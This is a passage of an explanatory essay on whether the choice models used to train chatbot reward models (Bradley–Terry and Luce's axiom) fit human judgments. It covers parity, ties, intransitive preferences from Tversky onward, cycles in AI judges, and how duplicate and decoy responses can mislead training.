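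This is the small-improvement argument, one of two that the philosopher Ruth Chang uses in *The possibility of parity* (2002) against the view that comparable things must be better, worse or equal. Chang holds that some options, such as a career in accounting and one in skydiving, are "on a par", a fourth relation. The other argument, from chaining, is meant to show that such options are still comparable. A warm response so inept that it is plainly worse than X could be improved in tiny steps until it became Y. If no single tiny step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then X and Y are comparable too. Critics reply that reasoning by tiny steps can also prove that a single grain of sand is a heap. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more sceptical of comparison, and holds that people value different goods in different ways and often have no practical reason to rank them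 on a common scale.

The small-improvement argument can be stated as a product test. Suppose raters split evenly between X and Y, and choose X+, a slightly improved X, over X 95% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the even split means X and Y have equal scores, so raters should also choose X+ over Y 95% of the time. If they still split evenly between X+ and Y, one side of the product test is 19 times the other, when the model requires them to be equal.

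But that result would not show that the responses are on a par, because half of the raters may always put frankness first and the other half warmth. Each rater would then have a complete ranking, and the disagreement would only be between raters. Hamilton and colleagues list extensions of Bradley–Terry with judge-specific covariates, which let the scores vary with characteristics of the person judging, and these might account for some of the disagreement. To find parity, a researcher would need to give all three comparisons to the same rater. Even then, the rater may not know which response is better, or "better" may be too vague to settle the case. Philosophers disagree about which explanation is right, but each one poses the same problem for the scores, because the rater has no single number to report.

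Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take such gaps seriously and cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in people. Their own example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They also give the best defence of the single score, that it suits narrow tasks where people are willing to commensurate their values, meaning to work out how the values weigh against one another in that context. They propose modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options on each value, commensurates the values, and then decides.

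With a detailed guideline, the rater can skip the middle stage. Someone who applies the kettle rules doesn't have to decide how much accuracy to trade for brevity, because the employer has already decided. OpenAI's instruction to accept a slightly less truthful response if it is much more helpful is looser, but it also assumes that truthfulness and helpfulness can be weighed against each other. So it is quite plausible that one response is always better *by the guideline*, at least where the guideline is detailed. That would be because someone chose the weights, which doesn't show that the underlying values have a common measure.

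The reply is much weaker for the rejected novelist. Raters told to pick the more helpful response get no guidance on whether frankness or warmth helps more, and a general-purpose chatbot receives many prompts like the novelist's. *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the newspaper Cherwell, reports Chang's view that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts value, and that acting on it at scale becomes misalignment. That seems too strong for limescale, where it matters little if a rule prefers the shorter of two good answers. For the novelist, a similar tie-breaker would decide how a chatbot talks to everyone in that position.

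### Ties and separate scores

When a rater must choose one of two responses, "they are equal", "they are on a par" and "I can't tell" all leave the same record, with one response chosen and the other rejected. If the rater effectively chooses at random, each response in such pairs wins about half the time, and the fitted gap between their scores is near zero, as though they were equal. If the rater falls back on a cue such as brevity, the shorter response wins consistently, and the network learns to score brevity as quality. NVIDIA's rule that raters should slightly prefer the shorter of two tied responses has this effect by design.

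Letting raters declare a tie keeps more of the information. Statisticians worked out how to fit such data decades ago. In the model that P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published in 1967, the rater calls a tie whenever the momentary values of the two responses lie within some threshold t of each other, so that

P(A wins) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − t).

Roger Davidson's model of 1970 instead treats the tie as a third outcome with a strength of its own:

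P(A wins) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B) + ν√(v(A)v(B))),

where ν sets how common ties are, and the chance of a tie has the last term of the denominator on top. With ν at zero, or t at zero, each model becomes Bradley–Terry.

The choice between Davidson's model and Rao and Kupper's matters when a developer drops ties before training, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Dropping ties doesn't change the fitted gap under Davidson's model, because the odds of A winning rather than B are v(A)/v(B) with or without ties. Under Rao and Kupper's model, it inflates the gap. If the true gap is 1 and the threshold makes equal responses tie a third of the time, A wins 58% of comparisons and B wins 16%. Once the ties are dropped, A wins 79% of the remaining comparisons, and the fitted gap is 1.3.

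Neither model can represent parity, though, because in both the chance of a tie depends only on the gap between two scores. If X and Y have the same score and X+ clearly beats X, then X+ must beat Y just as clearly. The novelist's rater would still have no way to say that X+ is better than X but not better than Y.

Separate scores for each attribute can do better. If X scores 5 for frankness and 1 for warmth, X+ scores 6 and 1, and Y scores 1 and 5, then X+ is better than X, but neither beats Y on both attributes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend scores of this kind because they make hard choices visible. They also suggest interval scores, where one response counts as better only if its whole range lies above the other's. Intervals fail when both responses have slightly improved versions. If X+ lies wholly above X, and Y+ wholly above Y, then whichever of X and Y has the lower upper end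 also lies wholly below the other's improved version, so the intervals settle at least one comparison that should stay open. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives each response a probability for every grade on a scale. This can capture disagreement, with two peaks for a response that some raters love and others hate, but the grades still run along one line from worst to best.

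Training usually still requires a single number, so developers have to combine the attribute scores into one reward. A weighted sum of those scores is still a scalar, but its weights make the trade-offs between attributes explicit. This is more open, since other people can inspect the weights and argue about them.

Scoring each attribute separately would not be enough for a chatbot to identify which choices are hard. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents which optimise several objectives are structurally unable to identify incommensurability. Separate scores show that each response is better on some attribute, but that is also true of many easy choices. For example, D is shorter than A and A is safer than D, but no rater using the kettle guideline would hesitate between them.

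## The assumption that comparisons are transitive

Any model with one score per response assumes that a rater who judges A better than B and B better than C will also judge A better than C, because the scores put all responses in a single order. But people who see the same pair twice do not always give the same answer, so researchers define transitivity in terms of the percentage of the time one response is chosen over another, in weak, moderate and strong versions.

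### Three versions

Suppose raters choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. Under weak stochastic transitivity, they must then choose A over C at least 50% of the time. The minimum is 70% under moderate stochastic transitivity and 80% under strong stochastic transitivity.

| Version | A must beat C | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least half the time | 50% or more |
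| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least as often as the smaller of the two percentages | 70% or more |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least as often as the larger of the two percentages | 80% or more |
| Bradley–Terry | at the rate that multiplying the odds gives | 90% |

Random-utility models usually assume that the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every response. A larger score gap then never lowers the higher-scoring response's chance of winning. If A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. A must therefore beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. This property is called strong stochastic transitivity, and it holds for any such noise distribution, not just those that produce a logistic curve.

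Transitivity depends on the disturbances having the same distribution. Suppose A's momentary value is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, B's to be 1, 6 or 8, and C's to be 3, 5 or 7. The values are independent, and each option's values average 5. Yet A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five of the nine possible combinations.

Random utility models in general, which allow any distribution over rankings, do not guarantee even the weak version. Suppose a third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two-thirds choose A over B, two-thirds B over C, and two-thirds C over A, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each rater is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, in a work on voting.

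*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can give the higher score to the majority's preferred response in every pair if and only if the majority's choices contain no cycle. The proof assumes nothing about the curve that links scores to percentages, so replacing the logistic curve with another would not remove this limit.

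### The kettle cycle

Disagreement between raters is not the only source of cycles. The kettle guideline produces one when a single rater applies it perfectly.

As before, A has no errors and 300 words, B has one error and 200 words, and C has two errors and 100 words. A and B differ by only one error, so rule 2 does not decide, and B beats A because it is shorter. C beats B for the same reason. But A and C differ by two errors, which is enough for rule 2, so A beats C.

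If a hundred raters all prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each response wins 100 of its 200 comparisons. When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry scores depend only on total wins, so all three responses get the same score. The model then predicts a 50% chance for each side in every pair, as it would if the raters had tossed coins, even though they were unanimous.

With unequal numbers of comparisons, the fit produces a meaningless ranking. Suppose a developer collects 300 comparisons of A with B and 100 of each other pair. In the fitted scores, B is first, C is 0.64 below B, and A is 0.64 below C. The model predicts that B will beat C 65% of the time, although C always wins. If the developer had collected the extra comparisons for B and C instead, C would have come first.

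No random utility model can explain the kettle cycle, whatever its distribution over rankings. In any such model, the probability that A beats C is at most the probability that A beats B plus the probability that B beats C. Under the kettle rules, both of those probabilities are zero, yet A always beats C.

The cycle arises because the threshold applies to differences. A difference of one error never counts, but a difference of two does. The thresholds in OpenAI's InstructGPT guideline could have the same effect. Each response in a series could beat the one before it by being much more helpful and only slightly less truthful. The last response might then lose to the first because it is much less truthful.

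A guideline writer can avoid this by having raters grade each response separately. If responses with at most one error count as "accurate" and the rest as "inaccurate", and the shorter response wins within each grade, then B beats A and both beat C. But the cutoff is arbitrary. A and B differ by one error, as do B and C, but only the difference between B and C affects the grades.

### Tversky's experiments

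In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky called rules of this kind lexicographic semiorders. In his example, an employer hires the more intelligent of two applicants unless their IQ scores are within three points of each other, and then hires the more experienced one. The threshold is reasonable because IQ scores are not perfectly reliable, but it can produce the same kind of cycle as the kettle rules.

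Tversky tested whether people would produce such cycles under conditions designed to encourage them. In the first experiment, students chose between pairs of gambles from a set of five. The first gamble paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less but raised the probability of winning by 1/24, so the fifth paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. The cards gave the prize as a number but showed the probability only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability easy to ignore. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were adjacent in the series and the better chance when they were far apart.

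Eight of 18 Harvard students showed this tendency in a preliminary session. The eight came back for five weekly sessions and judged each pair of gambles 20 times. One of them chose the first gamble over the second 75% of the time, the second over the third 85%, the third over the fourth 80% and the fourth over the fifth 85%, but chose the fifth over the first 85% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the expected direction, and the violations were significant for five by Tversky's statistical test. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

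The second experiment came closer to guideline-based judgment. Thirty-six students chose which of two college applicants to admit, using percentile scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. The instructions told them that intellectual ability mattered most, that the other two factors had some value, and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Fifteen students showed the expected pattern, and Tversky drew up new profiles for each of them to suit the threshold that student seemed to use. These students' majority choices formed cycles in 31% of triples. The best-fitting weakly transitive model predicted 20%, and the threshold rule predicted 30%.

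Both experiments selected people who seemed likely to produce cycles and gave them options designed to bring cycles out. The results therefore show that cycles can happen, including when people apply a stated order of importance, but not how common they are.

Tversky also proved that judgments can be intransitive without thresholds, which are only an extreme case. Suppose a rater compares two responses one attribute at a time and adds up the advantages on each side. With three or more attributes, these judgments are transitive only if each advantage counts in exact proportion to its size. The rater would then reach the same judgments by giving each response a total score and comparing the totals.

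For example, suppose three responses have these marks:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A rater who thinks large differences matter disproportionately might count a two-point lead as four and a one-point lead as one. X leads Y by two points on accuracy and trails by one on each of the other two attributes, so X wins by 4 to 2. Y beats Z and Z beats X by the same margin. The choices form a cycle even though the rater considers every attribute and uses no threshold.

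Tversky argued that people are more likely to compare options attribute by attribute when they see one attribute at a time, and more likely to judge each option as a whole when they see one option at a time. Instructing raters to check both responses for accuracy, then both for helpfulness, probably encourages attribute-by-attribute comparison.

### Cycles or changing rankings

Apparent cycles can also come from a person whose ranking changes. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a professor who meets a student three times a week, at an alumni centre, a library or a coffee shop. The student always offers two of the three places, and the professor picks the closer one. Because the professor teaches near a different place each day, over many weeks the alumni centre beats the library, the library beats the coffee shop, and the coffee shop beats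 the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. The choices look cyclic to the student, although the professor's ranking by distance is transitive on any given day.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested a different hypothesis, that people have a transitive ranking whenever they choose, but not always the same one. This is the random-utility model with any distribution over rankings, applied to one person. It allows majority cycles, but it rules out some results that weak stochastic transitivity permits. For example, if someone chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, the model requires that they choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

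Six of Tversky's eight participants had percentages outside these limits, but only one participant's violation was statistically significant. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the gambling experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles and 20 repetitions of each pair. Two of the 54 sets of choices violated the limits significantly, and both came from the same student. They also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled the choices of many people, and found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce.

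Not everyone accepts this conclusion. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, disputed the approach, which assumes that people draw a ranking at random for each choice. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, analysed Tversky's data and four replications, covering 116 people. They found that weak stochastic transitivity was a poor fit to the choices of three of Tversky's eight participants. Across the replications, they report strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for more than 20% of participants, and against any mixture of transitive rankings for about a quarter.

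*Risky decision making* reports that several recent attempts to replicate Tversky's study did not find the same pattern. But Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries on the same principle as the three lists of numbers above and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choice.

Most people's choices between gambles probably fit transitive rankings, while a minority probably show real cycles when given options that tend to produce them. That would not show that Bradley–Terry is right, because the two sides disagree about much weaker conditions than the model needs. Regenwetter and colleagues argue that a person's preferences are transitive at each moment, but their model allows majority cycles, which no set of scores can reproduce.

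These experiments also mostly concern people choosing for themselves. A changing ranking can't explain the kettle cycle, because the rules are the same in every comparison.

### Evidence from language models

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven language models on four tasks. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a self-driving car should sacrifice. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair many times, in both orders and with four versions of the instructions.

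The researchers then tested whether any single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise could explain the choices. They ranked the items by average win rate and fitted a curve relating differences in those averages to choice percentages, requiring only that the curve never fall. They then simulated 1,000 data sets from the curve and measured how far the real and simulated data fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. The real data fell significantly further short in nearly every combination of model and task. The difference remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed, so biases from wording and order could not account for it.

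With wording and order fixed, the excess shortfall averaged about 9 percentage points for one model on the car dilemmas but only 0.02 points for another on city populations. The test is also approximate because it uses average win rates in place of the unknown scores. The results are still good evidence that a single ordering with ordinary noise misdescribes these models.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's choices come from several orderings, each transitive. They fitted a mixture that picks an ordering at random for each choice, then either applies Bradley–Terry with that ordering's scores or tosses a coin. In most cases the mixture predicted the results for unseen pairs as well as or better than a single set of scores. The gains were largest on half-lives and the car dilemmas.

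The paper's human evidence is more limited. It comes from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people around the world judged the same kind of car dilemma. Chawla and colleagues used the data only to fit the mixture. One ordering accounts for 59% of the choices and protects children and pregnant women. Another accounts for 26% and protects law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives. A third accounts for the remaining 15%. Because the data pool many people's choices, the three orderings may belong to different people, and the data don't show whether any one person's choices form a cycle.

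The factual tasks show that a judge can be inconsistent even when the standard is certainly transitive. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. Two of the orderings fitted to the model DeepSeek-R1 14B put it third among the 50 cities in the test, while the most heavily weighted one put it 41st. City sizes can't form a cycle, so the inconsistency must come from errors in the model's judgments about Denver.

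AI judges of chatbot answers also produce cycles. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, asked three language models to compare long answers to the same question. The models violated transitivity at these rates:

| AI judge | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% |

The test counts only triples in which two of the choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, so that the third choice can complete a cycle. Random choices would violate transitivity in half of these triples, so all three models were far more consistent than chance.

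Cycle rates from different studies may not be comparable. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) counts a set of comparisons as cyclic if it contains at least one cycle, so larger sets give higher rates. If coin tosses decided every pairwise comparison among five answers, there would be at least one cycle 88% of the time.

A similar rate for people comparing chatbot responses would be more useful here. Jahan and colleagues' dataset contains 1.3 million human comparisons, but they report violation rates only for the AI judges. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large project to collect and clean comparison data, calls human preferences "often intransitive" but cites earlier work for this. The usual training dataset can't supply a rate, for the same reason that it can't fail the product test. To measure one, the same rater would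 have to compare the same three responses repeatedly, preferably with other pairs in between to make earlier answers harder to remember.

### Does "better" have to be transitive?

A cycle in someone's tastes, such as liking A more than B, B more than C, and C more than A, may be odd, but it is possible. The same cycle in judgments of which response is *better* seems more like a contradiction, though philosophers disagree about whether it is one.

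John Broome holds that "better than" is transitive because of what it means. "Better" is the comparative of "good", just as "taller" is the comparative of "tall". If a tree is taller than a house and the house is taller than a car, the tree must be taller than the car, and we know this without measuring them. On Broome's view the same is true of "better", so anyone whose judgments about what is better form a cycle has made a mistake.

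The kettle rater applied every rule correctly, so on Broome's view, the mistake is in the guideline. "Wins under the kettle rules" can form a cycle, just as "beats" does in rock, paper, scissors, so winning under the rules can't be the same as being better. At least one of the rater's three verdicts must therefore be false as a claim about which response is better.

Larry Temkin argues in *Rethinking the Good* (2012) that betterness itself may not be transitive. One of his cases begins with two years of terrible torture. Most people would say that a slightly milder torture lasting much longer is worse, that a still milder pain lasting longer again is worse than that, and so on, until the pain amounts to an extra mosquito bite each month over an immensely long life. If "worse" is transitive, the mosquito bites must be worse than the two years of torture, which almost nobody believes.

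Temkin's explanation is that different factors matter in different comparisons. Duration can decide which of two similarly severe pains is worse, but mosquito bites are never worse than torture, however long they last. The kettle rules are similar, since length decides between responses only when their accuracy is similar. On this view, all three of the kettle rater's verdicts could be true, and none of A, B and C would be the best. Temkin considers it a serious possibility that transitivity is false, but does not claim that the cases prove it.

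Defenders of transitivity reply that people have unreliable intuitions about enormous lengths of time. That is a reasonable objection to the mosquito-bite example, but it doesn't apply to comparisons between responses of 100 to 300 words.

Which view suits a guideline depends on why its writer included the threshold. If raters often miscount errors, a difference of one may be a counting mistake, and ignoring it is a rough way to apply an underlying standard of accuracy. That standard could be transitive, as city size is, and Broome's diagnosis then fits well. But the writer may believe that one extra error matters less than 100 extra words, while two extra errors matter more than 200 extra words. The cycle then follows from what the writer values, and correcting the error counts would not remove it.

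Cycles cause a practical problem on either view. Tversky gives the standard argument that someone with cyclic preferences is a "money pump", who will pay to swap x for y, y for z and z for x, and end up with the original item and less money. A developer who uses raters' judgments to find the best response has a similar problem. If the developer compares two of the kettle responses and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so the result depends entirely on which response is left out of the first comparison.

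Broome's view implies that the developer should repair the guideline. On Temkin's view, the guideline may be right, and the developer may need a model that can represent cycles.

### Methods that allow cycles

In Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, the developer trains a network to estimate the chance that a person would prefer one response to another, without scoring each response separately. The chatbot then learns by competing against other versions of itself. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, which here means a way of responding that no other can beat more than half the time.

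With the kettle guideline, the equilibrium is to write A, B and C each a third of the time and never write D. A rival that always wrote A would tie with A, lose to B and beat C, and so win half the time on average. A rival that always wrote B or always wrote C would do no better.

When the results are less lopsided, the proportions change. If B beats A 90% of the time, C beats B 60% and A beats C 70%, the equilibrium is to write A one time in seven, B two times in seven and C four times in seven. C appears most often even though it beats B only narrowly and loses clearly to A. If one response beats every other more than half the time, the equilibrium is to write that one every time, unless the developer penalises the chatbot for moving away from the starting model.

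When preferences form a cycle, the method does not identify a single best response. Users who ask the same question would receive different answers at random, including some that raters reliably judge worse than another available answer. The developer also loses a simple measure of quality, because a response's win rate depends on which responses it is compared with. A network that takes two responses as input has to evaluate 45 pairs to compare ten responses fully, whereas a reward model needs only ten scores.

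General preference models reduce that cost. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes one that gives each response a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version there are two numbers, x and y, and the log-odds that A beats B are

x(A) × y(B) − y(A) × x(B).

Swapping A and B reverses the sign, as it should. If y is 1 for every response, the formula becomes x(A) − x(B), which is Bradley–Terry. But the formula can also represent a cycle. Each response can be drawn as an arrow on a flat surface, with its tip at (x, y). If three arrows of length 2 are spaced evenly around a circle, each response beats the next one around the circle with log-odds of about 3.5, or 97% of the time.

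Two numbers per response are still too few to represent the preferences among all four kettle responses. Under this formula, one response beats another if the other's arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. A, B and C all beat D, so their arrows must lie within the same half-turn, and responses whose arrows lie within one half-turn can't form a cycle.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) found a similar limit in practice. Its data included sets of four responses in which one beat the other three, and those three formed a cycle. A general preference model with two numbers per response failed to learn the cyclic part. The paper's model, which separates the transitive and cyclic parts of the preferences, learned to identify the dominant response faster and became more accurate.

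Both papers show that such models can learn a cycle if the data contain one, but neither shows that the models are needed for real raters, because both built their cycles artificially. They started from a dataset with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and chose triples in which A beat B on one quality, B beat C on another, and C beat A on a third or on the first again. No rater applying a single guideline had made those three judgments.

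More flexible models are also more vulnerable to bad data. A model that assumes transitivity, such as Bradley–Terry, can average out a careless click that conflicts with the other comparisons. If most cycles in real data come from carelessness or near ties, a model that allows cycles may learn these errors as if they were real preferences.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* keeps Bradley–Terry as a smooth approximation to preferences that are noisy and partly intransitive. It looks for groups of similar comparisons that contradict one another, checks them against human-verified judgments, and corrects the conflicting ones or gives them less weight. This makes sense when a cycle comes from error, but with the kettle guideline it would mean changing or discounting a rater's correct answer.

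## The assumption that other options do not matter

Luce's rule applies to any number of options, and it assumes that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever the other options are. This assumption matters when developers ask raters to rank several responses at once. It can also matter when raters see only two, because a guideline can make the correct choice between them depend on whether a third response was available.

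### Luce's axiom and two similar conditions

Write p(a, S) for the probability of choosing option a from menu S, and let T be a smaller menu taken from S. Luce's choice axiom is that, for any a in T,

p(a, S) = p(T, S) × p(a, T),

where p(T, S) is the probability that the choice from S is one of the options in T. In the earlier example, people chose A from three options 50% of the time, and A or B 80% of the time, so they must choose A from the pair 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5% of the time.

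The constant-odds form of IIA follows in two steps. First, let T contain only a and b, and apply the axiom to each:

p(a, S) = p(T, S) × p(a, T)
p(b, S) = p(T, S) × p(b, T).

Then divide the first line by the second. The common factor cancels, leaving

p(a, S) / p(b, S) = p(a, T) / p(b, T).

The odds of a over b are therefore the same in every menu that contains both. In *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) prove that constant odds also imply the axiom, so the two conditions are equivalent. If each option in a pair always has some chance of being chosen, both conditions are equivalent to the logistic formula with one score per option.

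They also show how the axiom can hold when some options are never chosen. The chooser first keeps only the top-ranked options in a fixed ranking, then picks among those with Luce's odds. Raters who discard every dangerous response and follow their own taste among the rest could satisfy the axiom.

Two other conditions are easy to confuse with Luce's. The economist Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives is about voting, and requires a group's ranking of A against B to depend only on how each member ranks A against B, not on where anyone places C. The economist Amartya Sen's contraction consistency is about definite choices rather than probabilities. It requires someone who picks A from a large menu to also pick A from any smaller menu that still includes it. A rater who follows the kettle rules cannot meet this requirement, because whichever of A, B and C they pick from all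 three loses to one of the others in a pair.

Luce described the choice axiom as a probabilistic version of Arrow's principle. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues support this for a condition on individual choice that Arrow also used, but their result does not concern his voting condition. When the chooser picks exactly one option, the individual condition amounts to contraction consistency, which means that the option chosen from a set is also chosen from any smaller set that contains it.

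### Duplicates

Debreu raised the best-known objection in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. *Debreu's choice model* describes it in the form that later became standard, with a car, a blue bus and a red bus. Suppose half of commuters drive and half take the blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus, identical except for its colour. People who prefer driving have no reason to stop, so the bus passengers will probably split between the two buses.

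| Menu | Car | Blue bus | Red bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and blue bus | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| All three, according to Luce | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All three, more plausibly | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Suppose commuters split evenly between driving and taking a blue bus, and then a second bus is added that differs only in colour. Luce's rule predicts that a third of them will choose each option, because the odds of car over blue bus must stay at 1 to 1 and nobody has a reason to favour one bus over the other. The share who drive would fall from a half to a third, so a third of the drivers would give up their cars merely because a bus of another colour is available.

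Each commuter in this example can have a fixed ranking and satisfy contraction consistency, even though the odds for the whole crowd change. The derivation from Gumbel noise assumes that the disturbances are independent, which is wrong here because someone who dislikes the blue bus today will almost certainly dislike the red one too.

The same thing can happen with chatbot responses. Suppose raters split evenly between the frank reply to the rejected novelist and the warm one. The developer then adds a second warm reply that differs only in using "carry on" instead of "keep going". Luce's rule predicts that the frank reply's share will fall from a half to a third, even though no rater has changed their mind about frankness.

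In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) give an example with three guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". They conclude that human preferences about text do not satisfy IIA, because every message has near-equivalents. Near-duplicates are especially likely in chatbot training, where developers often generate all the responses to a prompt with the same model.

### How duplicates can mislead training

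Xu and colleagues show that duplicates can make a reward model favour the responses that fewer people like. Suppose 60% of people like one style of response, 40% like another, and nobody cares about differences within a style. The failure then takes four steps:

1. Raters choose the best of three responses, two in the popular style and one in the other.
2. Those who like the popular style split between its two examples, so the three responses get 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices.
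3. The reward model fits scores to these shares using Luce's formula. The less popular style comes out ahead by ln(40/30), or about 0.29.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to write in the style with the higher score, which only 40% of people like.

If raters had seen one response in each style, the shares would have been 60% and 40%, and the popular style would have led by about 0.41.

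In this setting, a style gets the lower score whenever its share of the choices is smaller than its share of the places on the menus. Suppose the starting model writes in the popular style 80% of the time and the developer samples menus from it. By Xu and colleagues' formula, among menus that contain both styles, the popular style fills on average 50% of the places on menus of two responses, 60% on menus of three, 66% on menus of four and 76% on menus of eight. With four responses per menu, a popular style that 60% of people like therefore gets the lower score. The popular style needs a larger majority the more often the starting model already writes in it.

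Direct preference optimisation fails in the same way because it fits the same formula. For both methods, the failure occurs only with menus of three or more options, which are common in some uses. For example, a model may suggest several replies to a customer-service agent, who sends one of them.

Two less common methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration, fail even with pairs because they treat the chatbot's probability of writing a response as a measure of how good it is. If 60% of people prefer the first of two styles, inclusive learning trains the chatbot to make each response in that style 1.5 times as likely as each response in the other. But if there are 10 possible responses in the first style and 100 in the second, the styles' total probabilities are in the ratio 15 to 100, so the chatbot writes in the more popular style only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues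 expect this to favour long answers, because there are more ways to word them.

Another test of the standard method used the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 supplied concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. The simulated raters chose an answer from GPT-4 about 70% of the time, whether they were offered one answer from each model or one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

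A reward model trained on the pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test comparisons. A reward model trained on the menus of four did worse than guessing and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher than GPT-4's. Three of the four answers on each menu came from GPT-4, so together they would have received 75% of the choices if all four had been equally good. They received about 70%, so the reward model learned that each was slightly worse than average.

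The experiment used one question, simulated raters and deliberately lopsided menus. If each menu had held two answers from each model, the same raters would have produced the right order. The experiment shows that the failure can occur in a real reward model, but not how often near-duplicates are distributed unevenly enough to cause it.

### Decoys

A duplicate takes choices from the option it resembles, but an inferior copy can add to them. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, television sets and film. In one example, the first beer cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, and the second cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. They then added a decoy that cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40. The decoy was clearly worse than the first beer, the target, but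 not clearly worse than the second, because it was cheaper.

Adding a decoy raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points across the six products. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. The effect was smaller when the same people chose twice. Among 93 students who did so, the target's share was 56% with the decoys present and 53% two weeks later without them. Huber and colleagues attribute the small difference partly to students repeating their earlier answers. Only 2% of these students' original choices were for the decoy itself.

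This attraction effect is harder to explain than the bus example, which a mixture of commuters with different fixed rankings can explain. The attraction effect violates regularity, the condition that adding an option never makes people more likely to choose one that was already there. Every random utility model satisfies regularity, because if people's rankings are fixed, a new option can only take first place away from an old one. No mixture of fixed rankings can therefore explain the beer choices.

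It is unclear how strongly the effect applies to raters. In later marketing research, the effect typically did not appear when people tasted a drink or judged a hotel room's quality from a photograph instead of reading a number for each attribute. Raters who only read the responses may therefore be less susceptible than those who first score each response on attributes such as accuracy and clarity.

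Huber and colleagues offer several possible explanations. A very poor decoy may make the target's weakness look smaller. Or people may compare every pair of options and choose the one that wins most often, in which case the decoy helps the target by giving it an easy win.

### Splitting a ranking into pairs

To save time, a developer can ask raters to rank several responses at once. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and OpenAI trained the reward model on every pair in the ranking, so a ranking of nine responses gave 36 pairs.

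Xu and colleagues suggest that converting larger menus into pairs might make training more reliable, but warn that it could have other flaws. The conversion doesn't help if raters name only their favourite. In the example with three responses, the two in the popular style are each the favourite of 30% of raters, and the third is the favourite of 40%. If each choice becomes two records, with the favourite beating each of the others, the third response beats each popular one by 40 to 30, the same wrong odds as before. A full ranking solves this problem, because 60% of raters place both popular responses above the third.

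The pairs from a full ranking come from judgments that raters made with the other responses in view. If a decoy made B look better than A, the dataset shows only that B beat A, as it would for a rater who preferred B without seeing the decoy.

Fitting the model can also create an attraction effect when no rater has changed their mind. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. If they compare only A and B, A wins 60% of the time and gets the higher score. Now the developer collects full rankings from 100 raters and splits them into pairs:

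| Response | Wins | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 over B, 60 over C | 120 |
| B | 40 over A, 100 over C | 140 |
| C | 40 over A, 0 over B | 40 |

Response B has the most wins, so Bradley–Terry now ranks it first. The model predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, even though 60% of raters prefer A. Every rater thinks response C is worse than B, but only some think it is worse than A, so C acts as a decoy. The fit works like the round-robin tournament that Huber and colleagues describe.

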